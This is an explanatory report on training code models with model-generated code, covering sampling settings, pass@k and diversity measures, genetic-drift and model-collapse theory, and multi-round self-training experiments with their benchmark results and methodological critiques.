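# Training code models on model-generated code: effects on output diversity and functional correctness

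## What is model-generated training data, and how are diversity and correctness measured?

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs, usually from a request in ordinary words. Developers first train it on a huge body of text and source code, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller, chosen set of examples that pair prompts with code. Programmers can write these examples by hand, but since late 2022 many developers have generated them with another language model, a script that rewrites existing code, or the same model they are about to train.

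Generated examples cost little to produce, and models often improve when trained on them. But a model trained on generated code learns the generator's patterns as well as its skill, so if the generator solves most problems in the same few ways, the model learns to do the same. Researchers call the extreme case model collapse, in which successive models get worse as they train on earlier models' output.

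### How a code model writes a program

A code model works in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as `return`, an opening bracket or part of a variable name. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text written so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a sequence of ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each comes up about 35% of the time.

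Because a model samples its output randomly, one prompt can yield many programs. Two of these programs may differ only in a variable name or, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, use entirely different algorithms.

Two kinds of setting shape the draw. Temperature, written T, divides every score before the softmax:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) illustrates this with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their probabilities are as follows.

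| Temperature | Token A (2.5) | Token B (1.35) | Token C (1.0) | Token D (−1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of token D from about 1 in 50 to less than 1 in 1,000. At temperature 0, most software always takes the top-scoring token, which researchers call greedy decoding. According to *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026), a high temperature explores more solutions to programming tasks but also produces more programs that are plainly wrong.

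Truncation sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before the draw. Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest group whose combined probability reaches p. With the scores above, a temperature of 1 and p = 0.9, top-p keeps tokens A, B and C and removes D. Truncation can make it impossible to generate the rare programs that form the tail of the model's distribution, while a low temperature only makes them rarer.

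*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) measures how much diversity top-p truncation removes, using a dataset of creative-writing prompts. Precision measures how closely the model's texts resemble human ones, and recall measures how much of the range of human texts the model covers. Top-p at 0.8 raised precision from 0.848 to 0.886 and cut recall from 0.086 to 0.033. Lighter truncation, with top-p at 0.9, lowered both. Stories leave more room for variety than code does, so the size of the effect may differ for code.

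Fine-tuning changes the model's scores, whereas temperature and truncation leave the model unchanged. For each token in a training example, the cross-entropy loss adds −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token given the preceding ones. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total.

This loss does not depend on whether the program runs. It penalises probability placed on a different but equally correct program, just as it penalises probability placed on a broken one. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. For example, if seven out of ten examples continue a given text with `for` and three with `while`, the model should assign them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The mix of programs in a training set therefore matters, as does the quality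 of each program.

Perplexity is calculated from the same quantity. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it measures how unexpected a text is to a given model. Four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a perplexity of about 2.2, roughly as if the model were choosing between two equally likely options at each step. Common boilerplate has low perplexity, while an unusual program has high perplexity whether it is ingenious or broken.

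### Where the generated examples come from

Raw code is plentiful, but clear requests paired with code that does what they ask are scarce. To train Codex, an early code model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gathered Python files from 54 million public repositories and still had 159 gigabytes after filtering.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Magicoder*, tested whether existing code could replace model-generated training data. They collected 75,000 functions with their comments and fine-tuned CodeLlama-Python, a model with 7 billion parameters, to write each function from its comment. The model solved 34.1% of HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python problems, both before and after fine-tuning. Its average score across six other programming languages fell from 29.6% to 24.1%. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples generated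 by a stronger model raised the two scores to 55.5% and 37.8%. Wei and colleagues suspect that the comments and functions matched too loosely to teach the model much.

So skilled people have to spend time writing proper pairs. *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs* (Chen, Arthur and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Oracle, adds other drawbacks of human data: programmers differ in skill, their code may contain private information, and some programming languages have few users to learn from. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) cites a cost comparison from outside programming. Labelling 3,000 sentences as positive or negative cost $221 to $300 with human workers and $14.37 with the language model GPT-3. However, a classifier reached only 76% accuracy with 6,000 GPT-3 labels, compared with 88% with 3,000 human labels.

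Generated data has three sources. Suppose the request is "return the largest number in a list". With self-sampled data, the model being trained writes an answer, say `return max(xs)`, and the developers add the request and answer to its training set. With teacher-generated data, a different and usually stronger model writes the answer, perhaps a version that also handles an empty list, and the weaker model trains on it. Rule-based expansion uses a script instead of a language model. The script takes an existing `return max(xs)`, renames `xs` to `values` and stores the result as a new example. Such rules are fast and predictable, but Nadăs and colleagues caution that simple ones, such as swapping words for synonyms, seldom introduce new patterns.

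Most of the recipes in use descend from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues wrote 175 tasks by hand, then prompted GPT-3 to write new ones by showing it eight tasks at a time, six human-written and two from its own earlier output. GPT-3 also wrote the inputs and answers. A filter kept a new task only if its wording stayed below a similarity threshold with every task already in the pool. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 itself on the resulting set of about 52,000 instructions, so the data is self-sampled. It covers tasks of all sorts rather than code in particular. One of the team checked 200 examples by hand and found that 92% described a valid task, 58% had an acceptable answer, and 54% were valid in every part. Despite these faults, fine-tuning made GPT-3 much better at following instructions.

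Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) adapted the recipe to use a separate teacher model, with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 writing 52,000 examples to train the smaller LLaMA 7B. Chaudhary's *Code Alpaca* (2023) used programming seed tasks instead and produced 20,000 examples for less than $200. Later papers often name ChatGPT as Code Alpaca's teacher, but the project's documentation lists text-davinci-003.

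Evol-Instruct starts from existing tasks and makes them harder. In the version for code, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, fed the Code Alpaca tasks to gpt-3.5-turbo with one of five instructions:

- add a constraint of about ten words
- replace a common requirement with a rarer one
- demand more steps of reasoning
- include faulty code as a distraction
- set a tighter limit on time or memory

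Repeated rounds enlarged the set to about 78,000 examples. Luo and colleagues stopped the process when the fine-tuned model's score on a separate set of problems dropped.

Wei and colleagues objected that both code recipes rely on very little human input, 21 seed tasks for one and five rewriting instructions for the other. In their own method, OSS-Instruct, a program picks 1 to 15 consecutive lines at random from a real open-source file, and the teacher model invents a problem inspired by those lines and solves it. For instance, a few import statements for an electric-motor library led to a task about training a motor controller. They obtained about 75,000 examples from 80,000 such snippets. They removed duplicates but kept incomplete solutions because they thought a model could still learn from them.

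The student can outperform its teacher in this set-up. In one experiment by Wei and colleagues, the teacher was Mixtral, an open general-purpose model that solved 39.6% of HumanEval+. After training on 20,000 of Mixtral's examples, CodeLlama-Python rose from 34.1% to 55.5%. Wei and colleagues credit both the real code in the seeds and what the student had learned in its first stage of training, but their experiment does not separate the two.

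### Counting correct programs

Researchers now grade generated programs by functional correctness, which means they run each program against tests and count it as correct if it passes them all. Comparing a program word for word with a reference solution is a poor way to grade it, since correct programs can look nothing alike. When the Codex team tried this with BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

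HumanEval, released with Codex, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which has 974 entry-level Python tasks with three tests each; 500 of the tasks are reserved for evaluation.

Incorrect code can pass a small set of tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that should return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's version sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which loses the order, yet it passed every HumanEval test. The paper's HumanEval+ benchmark keeps the 164 HumanEval problems but raises the average number of tests per problem to about 764. Measured success rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on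 the number of attempts, and the ranking of some models changed. MBPP+ similarly extends MBPP, with about 35 times as many tests.

More tests do not help if a model has already trained on the problems, so *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) scores a model only on problems published after its training data ends. The problems come from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, with 511 collected in the first year and about 17 tests each. Some models did well on HumanEval but poorly on LiveCodeBench. Most of these were openly available fine-tuned models, which may have overfit to HumanEval-style exercises. A gain on HumanEval alone is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuning recipe works. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) also puts the best success rates on HumanEval above 95%, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

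Results on all these benchmarks usually appear as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test, averaged over problems. Drawing exactly k samples gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c samples that pass, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no passing program. Take ten samples of which three pass. For k = 1 the fraction is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 possible groups, and 21 of them consist entirely of failures, which gives 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.30)^5 yields only 0.83. The Codex paper shows that the shortcut is biased.

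Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a hundred near-copies of one program are little more likely to include a correct solution than a single copy. At large k, pass@k therefore depends on the variety of the samples as well as the model's skill.

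### Counting different programs

Output diversity is harder to pin down, since it can refer to wording, structure or method. These two programs both add up the whole numbers from 1 to a given limit:

```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        s += i
    return s
```

```python
def total(limit):
    result, current = 0, 1
    while current <= limit:
        result = result + current
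        current = current + 1
    return result
```

The two programs share no lines, but they use the same method of going through the numbers and keeping a running sum. A third program, `return n * (n + 1) // 2`, uses a different method that takes one step however large n is.

The simplest measure of diversity is based only on wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. The eight tokens `x = 0 ; y = 0 ;` contain seven pairs, five of them different, so the score for pairs is 0.71. The repetition rate is the remaining 0.29. Calculating the score requires no model or judgement, but by this measure the two loops above are quite different.

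Embedding distance is meant to measure how programs differ beyond their wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of code, so that similar pieces get similar lists. The distance between two lists is used to measure how different the programs are. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) compared a leading code-embedding model with the judgments of six large language models on whether pairs of programs used different algorithms. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the embedding model scored 0.686. Training it on about 14,000 labelled pairs raised its score to 0.727, which is still only a rough match.

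The most direct way to measure diversity is to label each program's method and count the different labels. Jangra and Muresan had a language model label programs by 13 general approaches, 64 techniques and 22 data structures. For one problem, one human solution simulates the process step by step with an array, and another uses bit operations and a precomputed table. Of 1,000 pairs of human programs that the earlier checks had selected as algorithmically different, 80 received identical labels, so the labels miss some differences.

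Entropy accounts for how evenly programs are split among methods, which a count of methods ignores. It is −Σ p log p, summed over the options with their shares p, and its exponential is an effective number of options. If ten programs split evenly between a loop and the formula, that number is 2. If nine use the loop and one uses the formula, it is about 1.4. The same calculation applies to choosing a single token. The four candidates in the table above amount to 1.6 effective choices at temperature 0.5, 2.6 at temperature 1 and 3.4 at temperature 2.

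The Vendi score extends this idea to programs without labels. It takes the matrix of pairwise similarities between n programs, scales it so that its eigenvalues sum to 1, and computes the exponential of their entropy. The score ranges from 1, when all the programs are identical, to n, when they are entirely dissimilar. Jangra and Muresan used it to compare 24 code models with human contestants on 1,000 problems. The human programs scored 14.27 on average. The most varied model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 4.84 with 50 samples per problem, about twice as many programs as in the human pool. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, because the human pool was a small part of all human submissions and the selection steps favoured dissimilar programs. Changing the temperature and prompt raised a model's score to at most about 70% of the human level.

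None of these diversity measures depends on whether a program works. A model sampled at a very high temperature can score well on all of them by producing many different programs that don't work, so a diversity figure is most useful when it covers only the programs that pass their tests.

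## Why would training on its own samples narrow what a model writes?

Fine-tuning moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data. If the model generated that data, the frequencies already match its probabilities, apart from sampling error, so in an idealised case training changes nothing. Real training departs from that case in several ways, most of which shift probability from rare programs to common ones.

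Suppose a model has four ways to solve a task and picks method A with probability 0.60, B with 0.25, C with 0.10 and D with 0.05. The figures calculated from these probabilities below are illustrations rather than measurements. They treat the choice of method as a single draw, though a real model may spread it over many tokens.

### Agreement is all the loss measures

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, write down the goal of each round of recursive self-training. The next model is the one that maximises

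E[log p(c | x)], with x drawn from the prompts and c from the current model

Here c is a program and p(c | x) is the probability that the next model assigns to c given x. This expression is the ordinary fine-tuning loss with its sign reversed, so it has no term for correctness. Song and colleagues conclude that this kind of training only enforces self-consistency, because the next model learns to imitate the current one.

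If method A contains a bug and method B does not, a better model would move some probability from A to B, perhaps giving them 0.30 and 0.55. But this change would raise the average loss on the current model's samples from 1.03 to 1.25, so training on those samples would discourage it.

The missing term for correctness does not narrow the output by itself, though. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that a model trained on exact samples from its own distribution has an expected gradient of zero. The gradient is the direction in which training changes the model, and the proof takes one line:

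E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) · ∇p(y)/p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the updates from the different samples cancel out on average, and the model keeps both its bugs and its variety. But if another part of the process shifts the model, nothing in this training corrects it.

### Finite samples lose the tail

The zero is an average over infinitely many samples, but a training set is finite. If the developers draw twenty programs from the example model, the chance that none of them uses method D is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The chance that none uses method C is 0.12. A model that copied the observed frequencies exactly would then give the missing method a probability of zero, and the method could not reappear in later samples. Neural networks seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a lost method may keep a very low probability.

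Two of the twenty programs might also use method D by chance, which would double its probability in the next round. The expected probability of each method therefore stays at 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, however many rounds follow.

Diversity still falls. One way to measure it is 1 − Σp², the chance that two programs drawn from the model use different methods, which starts at 0.565 in the example. Now train a perfect copyist on n samples and draw two programs from it. With probability 1/n both draws trace back to the same training example, and the methods are bound to match. Otherwise they trace back to two separate examples, which differ as often as two draws from the old model did. So

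expected new diversity = (1 − 1/n) × old diversity

With n = 20, diversity shrinks by 5% a round on average and halves in about 14 rounds. Each method's average probability can stay the same while this happens because the average is taken across many separate runs. If a thousand laboratories repeated the experiment for long enough, about 600 would end up with a model that uses only method A and about 50 with one that uses only D. The average across laboratories would match the starting probabilities, even though each model would have only one method left.

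Biologists call this process genetic drift, the loss of gene variants by chance in a small population. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of drift, exactly describes a learner that copies the frequencies it observes. Its simulations matched the model's formula to within 0.5%.

The speed of drift depends on n, which is hard to determine for a code model. For a habit that cuts across all prompts, such as preferring `for` to `while`, every program in the training set counts as a sample. With 5,000 programs a round, five rounds would remove about 0.1% of the diversity. For the choice of method on one particular task, only the samples for that task count directly, and many recipes draw just one. With n = 1, the formula gives zero diversity after a single round. A model that memorised its one answer to each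 prompt would lose all its diversity this way, but a real network shares its parameters across prompts and usually stops well short of memorising, so its loss falls somewhere between these two extremes. In the experiments of Song and colleagues, described in the next section, code models lose much of their accuracy within five rounds, and drift in shared habits is far too slow to account for that.

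For rare options the number that matters is n times p, the expected count in a training set. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, derive an approximate formula for the chance that an option with starting probability p has died out by round t:

exp(−2np/t)

With 5,000 samples a round, an option with p = 0.05 is practically certain to survive five rounds, while an option that appears once in 5,000 programs has a 67% chance of disappearing by then. Benati and colleagues also tested their theory on a small neural network trained to predict sequences with 30 possible states. They repeatedly retrained it on its own predictions, using 100,000 samples each time. Over 100 runs, it took an average of 311 rounds for the first state to disappear, and the spread of extinction times closely matched what the theory predicted.

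All of this assumes fresh random draws in every round, but software often fixes the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of draws, to make results reproducible. *Break Step* (2026), a study of text models, reports that when every round reuses the same seed, a phrase favoured by the replayed draws keeps becoming more common, while repetition builds up slowly if the seed changes. Its remedy is to give each request its own seed.

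### Sampling settings sharpen the distribution

Drift has no preferred direction, but a low temperature does. If developers sample at temperature T and the next model fits the samples perfectly, each probability p becomes

p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

Repeating the step multiplies the exponents. The table applies the formula to the four methods.

| Temperature and rounds | A | B | C | D | Diversity (1 − Σp²) |
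|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 0.7, one round | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 0.7, five rounds | 0.99 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.3, one round | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| 1.3, five rounds | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

At a temperature of 0.7, the odds of A over B start at 2.4 to 1 and rise to 3.5 to 1 after one round and about 180 to 1 after five. The table assumes unlimited samples, so a larger training set would not slow this down. The effect also doesn't depend on the quality of the code, so the odds would rise just as quickly if A were the buggy method.

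*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) treats this effect as a learning signal that needs no correctness labels. At the start of a round, the expected push on each option's score is proportional to the option's frequency in the samples minus its probability under the model being trained. In the example, this difference is 0.72 − 0.60 = +0.12 for A and negative for the other three options, so training pushes A's score up and the others down. *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?* (2026) proves a more general version, in which training on samples from a distribution raised to a power above 1 moves a model towards lower entropy. The theorem covers the direction of the first step, while the size and path of the change depend on the training algorithm.

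Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* that, without truncation, the temperature used to sample the training data and the temperature used after training combine roughly as a product. So a model trained on samples drawn at 0.7 and then run at 0.7 behaves much like the original model at 0.49.

A temperature above 1 has the opposite effect, as the last two rows of the table show. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) derives this effect for a model that learns from a flattened copy of its own distribution. In that derivation, likely tokens lose probability, unlikely tokens gain it, and their ranking stays the same. Flattening makes broken programs more likely as well as unusual ones, so high-temperature training is usually combined with truncation. In some experiments this combination has improved code models, as a later section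 explains.

Truncation narrows the output even at temperature 1. Top-p at 0.9 rules out method D, whereas twenty samples drawn without truncation would miss it only about a third of the time. Truncation also leaves fewer tokens to choose from as a model grows more confident. With top-p at 0.95, a token with a probability of 0.95 or more is the only one that can be drawn. In the model that Sumit and colleagues trained on its own answers, 73% of tokens were this probable at the start and 90% were after five rounds.

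### Fitting errors and filters

So far the next model has fitted its training data perfectly. Real networks do not, and the way they miss affects diversity too.

Sumit and colleagues measured this narrowing in Qwen3-1.7B, a small general-purpose language model. They had it answer 3,000 trivia questions once each at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, trained it on those answers for two passes, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. The average entropy per token fell by 60% between the first set of answers and the fifth, from 0.293 to 0.117. This is equivalent to a drop from about 1.34 to 1.12 effective choices per token.

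They then removed the suspected causes. The table gives the share of entropy that the model kept from one round to the next.

| Change to the loop | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| None | 0.795 |
| No truncation | 0.856 |
| Half the answers, two passes | 0.881 |
| All the answers, one pass | 0.944 |

The last two rows involve the same amount of training, so the extra steps alone don't explain the damage from the second pass. The second pass pulls the model towards the one answer it happened to give, even though its own distribution contained several. With one pass and no truncation, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first set and 0.296 in the fifth, as the zero-gradient argument predicts. Sumit and colleagues ran that version only once, and short trivia answers are very different from programs. Still, this result is the clearest evidence that narrowing comes from particular choices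 in the training loop rather than from self-training itself.

Not every fitting error makes a model narrower. Gilestro ran several kinds of small network through the same loop and compared them with pure drift. Two networks that generate sequences spread some probability onto items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than under pure drift, although some of the diversity they kept was spurious. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster than under pure drift. Without any real data, it went from producing thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen rounds.

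Errors that spread out a model's distribution also do harm. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) compared six ways of sampling from language models over repeated rounds of training on their own text. Greedy decoding and beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, made the models deteriorate fastest, but plain sampling at temperature 1 also caused problems. With GPT-2, an early language model, plain sampling gave varied and fluent text at first. It later gave the worst perplexity on real text of all the random methods, and the output ended up very unlike human writing. This is likely because plain sampling produces the model's mistakes along with its rare successes, and the model learns both in the next round.

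Filtering can also bias the training set toward easy tasks. To keep broken programs out, developers can run each sample and discard the failures. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and 10% of the time on a hard one, a hundred samples of each leave 90 easy programs and 10 hard ones, so a set that began evenly split is now 90% easy. Song and colleagues express this as a reweighting that multiplies each program's share of the pool by its chance of acceptance. The formal definition they give just before it holds every task's share fixed, which would require a quota for each task. Their experiments instead collect samples until 5,000 have passed, which allows easy tasks to make up most of the set.

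The same thing can happen within a task. If methods C and D pass half as often as A and B, perhaps because the model was trained on them less, filtering cuts D's share from 5% to 2.7%. Unlike sharpening, filtering removes failures, and the later experiments with filters address whether that is worth the loss of diversity.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that biases from decoding and selection tend to grow over successive rounds of training, with each round starting from a slightly thinner tail than the last.

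### Model collapse as a general theory

The best-known account of this narrowing came from outside programming. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues asked what would happen to future language models once earlier models had written much of the web. They described two stages of decline. In early model collapse, a model loses information about the tail of the original distribution. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with far less variety.

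They traced the decline to three kinds of error that compound from one model to the next. Statistical error, which they consider the main one, comes from finite samples. Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the true distribution, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Approximation error comes from the training procedure.

Shumailov and colleagues proved two results about simple cases. A model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in a finite sample, like the one in the example above, must eventually produce a single outcome if it is repeatedly retrained on its own samples. When a Gaussian (bell curve) is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its variance shrinks to zero and its expected distance from the original data grows without limit. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) strengthens results of this kind and shows that collapse in such simplified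 settings is certain unless the data grow fast enough or earlier data stay in the training set.

An experiment with language models used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and text from Wikipedia. Each new model trained on text the previous one had generated. Over nine rounds, the answer to a prompt about medieval church towers turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models wrote more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance dropped only slightly.

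The experiment doesn't isolate finite-sample error, the primary error in the theory. OPT-125m generated its text with beam search, which favours likely sequences in every round and so sharpens the distribution however large the sample is. In the comparison of sampling methods described above, beam search was among the methods that led to collapse fastest.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) raise broader objections in *Position*. They reviewed 28 papers and found eight meanings of "model collapse", ranging from vanishing variety to any loss of accuracy. They show that the distance in the Gaussian proof grows because the average drifts randomly, and that the shrinking variance is a separate effect. In the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity on real text rose, fell, then levelled off at 12.5–50% above the first model's, which would not qualify as collapse under several of the eight definitions.

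They also object that most of the alarming results assume each generation of data replaces the last. On the web, new text is added to the old, which keeps the error bounded. Even for a model that copies its data perfectly, the expected number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the sample size times the starting entropy, which at the scale of the web would allow for trillions of successive models.

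Schaeffer and colleagues write about pretraining, and their reassurance applies only partly to fine-tuning, because a fine-tuning set may hold a few thousand programs and a developer can easily replace all of them in each round. Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that models will lose some of the tail of the distribution, but they don't know how much or how fast.

### Does the spread of programs shrink to one dimension?

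Song and colleagues offer another explanation for code models. They represent each prompt and program as a vector, a list of numbers like the embeddings used to compare programs. The covariance matrix of these vectors, Σ, describes how far they spread in each direction. Its largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is the spread in the widest direction, and its second largest, λ₂, is the spread in the next widest. If λ₁/λ₂ is very large, the programs differ mainly in one direction.

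They then assume that every round of training changes the spread in the same linear way:

Σ(t+1) = A Σ(t) Aᵀ

Suppose each round of training applies the same matrix A, which stretches one direction more than any other. If A leaves the first direction unchanged and shrinks the second by a fifth, and the spread starts out equal, the ratio of the variances in the two directions, λ₁/λ₂, is 9.3 after five rounds and 87 after ten. Song and colleagues take this growing imbalance as a reason for generated code to become less diverse.

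The result depends almost entirely on the choice of A. If A shrinks every direction equally, the ratio stays the same, and if A changes nothing, the spread stays the same too. Song and colleagues call the equation a local approximation, but they do not derive it from the training procedure or estimate A from a trained model. They therefore describe what narrowing would look like if one direction dominated, but do not explain why one would.

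The paper also gives two conflicting versions of the result. Proposition 2.1, in the main text, allows any A whose largest stretching factor exceeds its second largest. It states that λ₁/λ₂ approaches a finite limit unless the starting spread is confined to one direction. Proposition E.1, in the appendix, also requires A to be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and the starting spread to line up with A's eigenvectors. It states that the ratio grows without bound.

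The appendix version is correct for the example of shrinking by a fifth, which meets both sets of conditions. Under the main-text version, the ratio should tend to 1, meaning no narrowing, but direct calculation gives a ratio of 87 after ten rounds, and it is still rising.

The main text wrongly assumes that A stretches the same directions in every round, which may not hold if A also rotates the vectors. For example, if A doubles one direction and then makes a quarter turn, it stretches the other direction in the next round. If λ₁ and λ₂ start equal, λ₁/λ₂ then alternates between 4 and 1 indefinitely. The appendix proves only Proposition E.1, which has stricter conditions, and there is no reason to expect a real training round to meet them.

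Measurements could show whether the spread of real programs behaves this way. Song and colleagues define a score for how far the main directions shift between rounds, but they report no scores or eigenvalues for any of their models. Their evidence that code models decline comes from running the programs.

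## What happens when a code model is trained on its own output for several rounds?

Song and colleagues ran the most complete test of recursive self-training on code. They put four code models through five rounds, and all four ended up solving far fewer problems than at the start. Another team retrained a smaller model for ten generations but did not run tests on the programs it wrote. Both experiments show that repeated self-training can change a code model a great deal, but neither is well designed to show why.

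### Five rounds without a filter

For their main experiments, Song and colleagues used open models from 2023 and 2024 with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote programs for a fixed pool of prompts, and the next model trained on 5,000 of those programs for 3,000 steps. In the unfiltered version, every program went into the training set whether or not it worked. Later sections cover the versions that added filters or a small share of fresh verified code.

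The table gives pass@1 in per cent before training, after one round and after five.

| Model | HumanEval+ before | Round 1 | Round 5 | MBPP+ before | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 29.4 | 17.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 26.2 | 4.3 | 58.2 | 26.7 | 8.2 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 16.5 | 10.4 | 49.2 | 29.6 | 17.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 18.3 | 13.4 | 38.8 | 26.2 | 21.4 |

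Qwen2.5-Coder started with the best scores of the four models on both benchmarks and finished with the worst on HumanEval+. Code Llama, the largest, held up best. Song and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-Coder fell so far because it had learned from richer code data, but credit Code Llama's resilience to its stronger pretraining. These explanations conflict, and four models are too few to test either. The models' training data also differed. SantaCoder trained on code alone, while 20–30% of the training mix for StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder was related text, such as problem statements and commit messages.

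Every model's score fell by more percentage points on MBPP+ than on HumanEval+, and Song and colleagues describe the MBPP+ decline as more severe in all cases. As a share of their starting scores, though, Qwen2.5-Coder and Code Llama lost slightly more on HumanEval+.

On the harder contest problems of LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder dropped from 23.8% to 3.3% in one round and to zero by the fifth. Code Llama dropped from 4.5% to 0.3%. SantaCoder and StarCoder2 had little or no room to fall, since they started at 1.8% and zero. Oddly, StarCoder2 did worse here than SantaCoder, which it beat easily on the other benchmarks. The LiveCodeBench scores may partly depend on whether a model writes its answer in the expected format.

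The scores are also noisier than they look. Song and colleagues describe pass@1 as the mean over 200 samples per problem, drawn at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95. But all forty unfiltered HumanEval+ and MBPP+ scores from rounds 1 to 5 correspond to whole numbers of solved problems. SantaCoder's 9.15% on HumanEval+, for instance, is 15 of the 164 problems. Averages over 200 samples would almost never produce this pattern, so the scores probably come from one program per problem. In that case, chance alone could move a HumanEval+ score near 10% by four or five points. The total declines are larger than that, but some of the changes between later rounds are not. SantaCoder's HumanEval+ score, for example, fell by the equivalent of three problems between rounds 1 and 5.

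On each of the two main benchmarks, three of the four models had more than 60% of their total drop in score in the first round. The theory of model collapse describes errors that build up from one model to the next. These have little chance to build up in one round, so something in a single round of this fine-tuning was already doing serious harm.

### Loss of variety does not explain the fall

A model's pass@1 on a problem is the total probability it gives to correct programs. Pure drift doesn't change the expected probability of any program, so average pass@1 over many runs would stay the same. Sharpening acts like a lower temperature. It lowers pass@1 on problems where the model's most likely program is wrong, but the Codex team got their best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2, well below the 0.8 that Song and colleagues used, so a model that had only become sharper would probably have scored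 higher than before.

The models therefore seem to have picked up new errors. Song and colleagues looked for these by running 500 programs from the unfiltered loop for up to five seconds each. They did not check the output against tests, so a program that ran without an error could still be wrong.

| Outcome | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without an error | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Stopped at a failed import | 49.2% | 30.6% |
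| Used an undefined name | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Ran out of time | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Any other error | 42.8% | 64.2% |

Song and colleagues add the first two rows together and report that the "relaxed pass" rate fell from 55.4% to 34.6%. A failed import often means only that the test machine lacks a library, so it is reasonable not to count it as a fault in the program. But Python stops at that line, so the rest of the program is not tested. Most of the programs counted in the 55.4% stopped this way. The share that ran cleanly was tiny in both rounds, and the difference between 31 programs and 20 could be chance.

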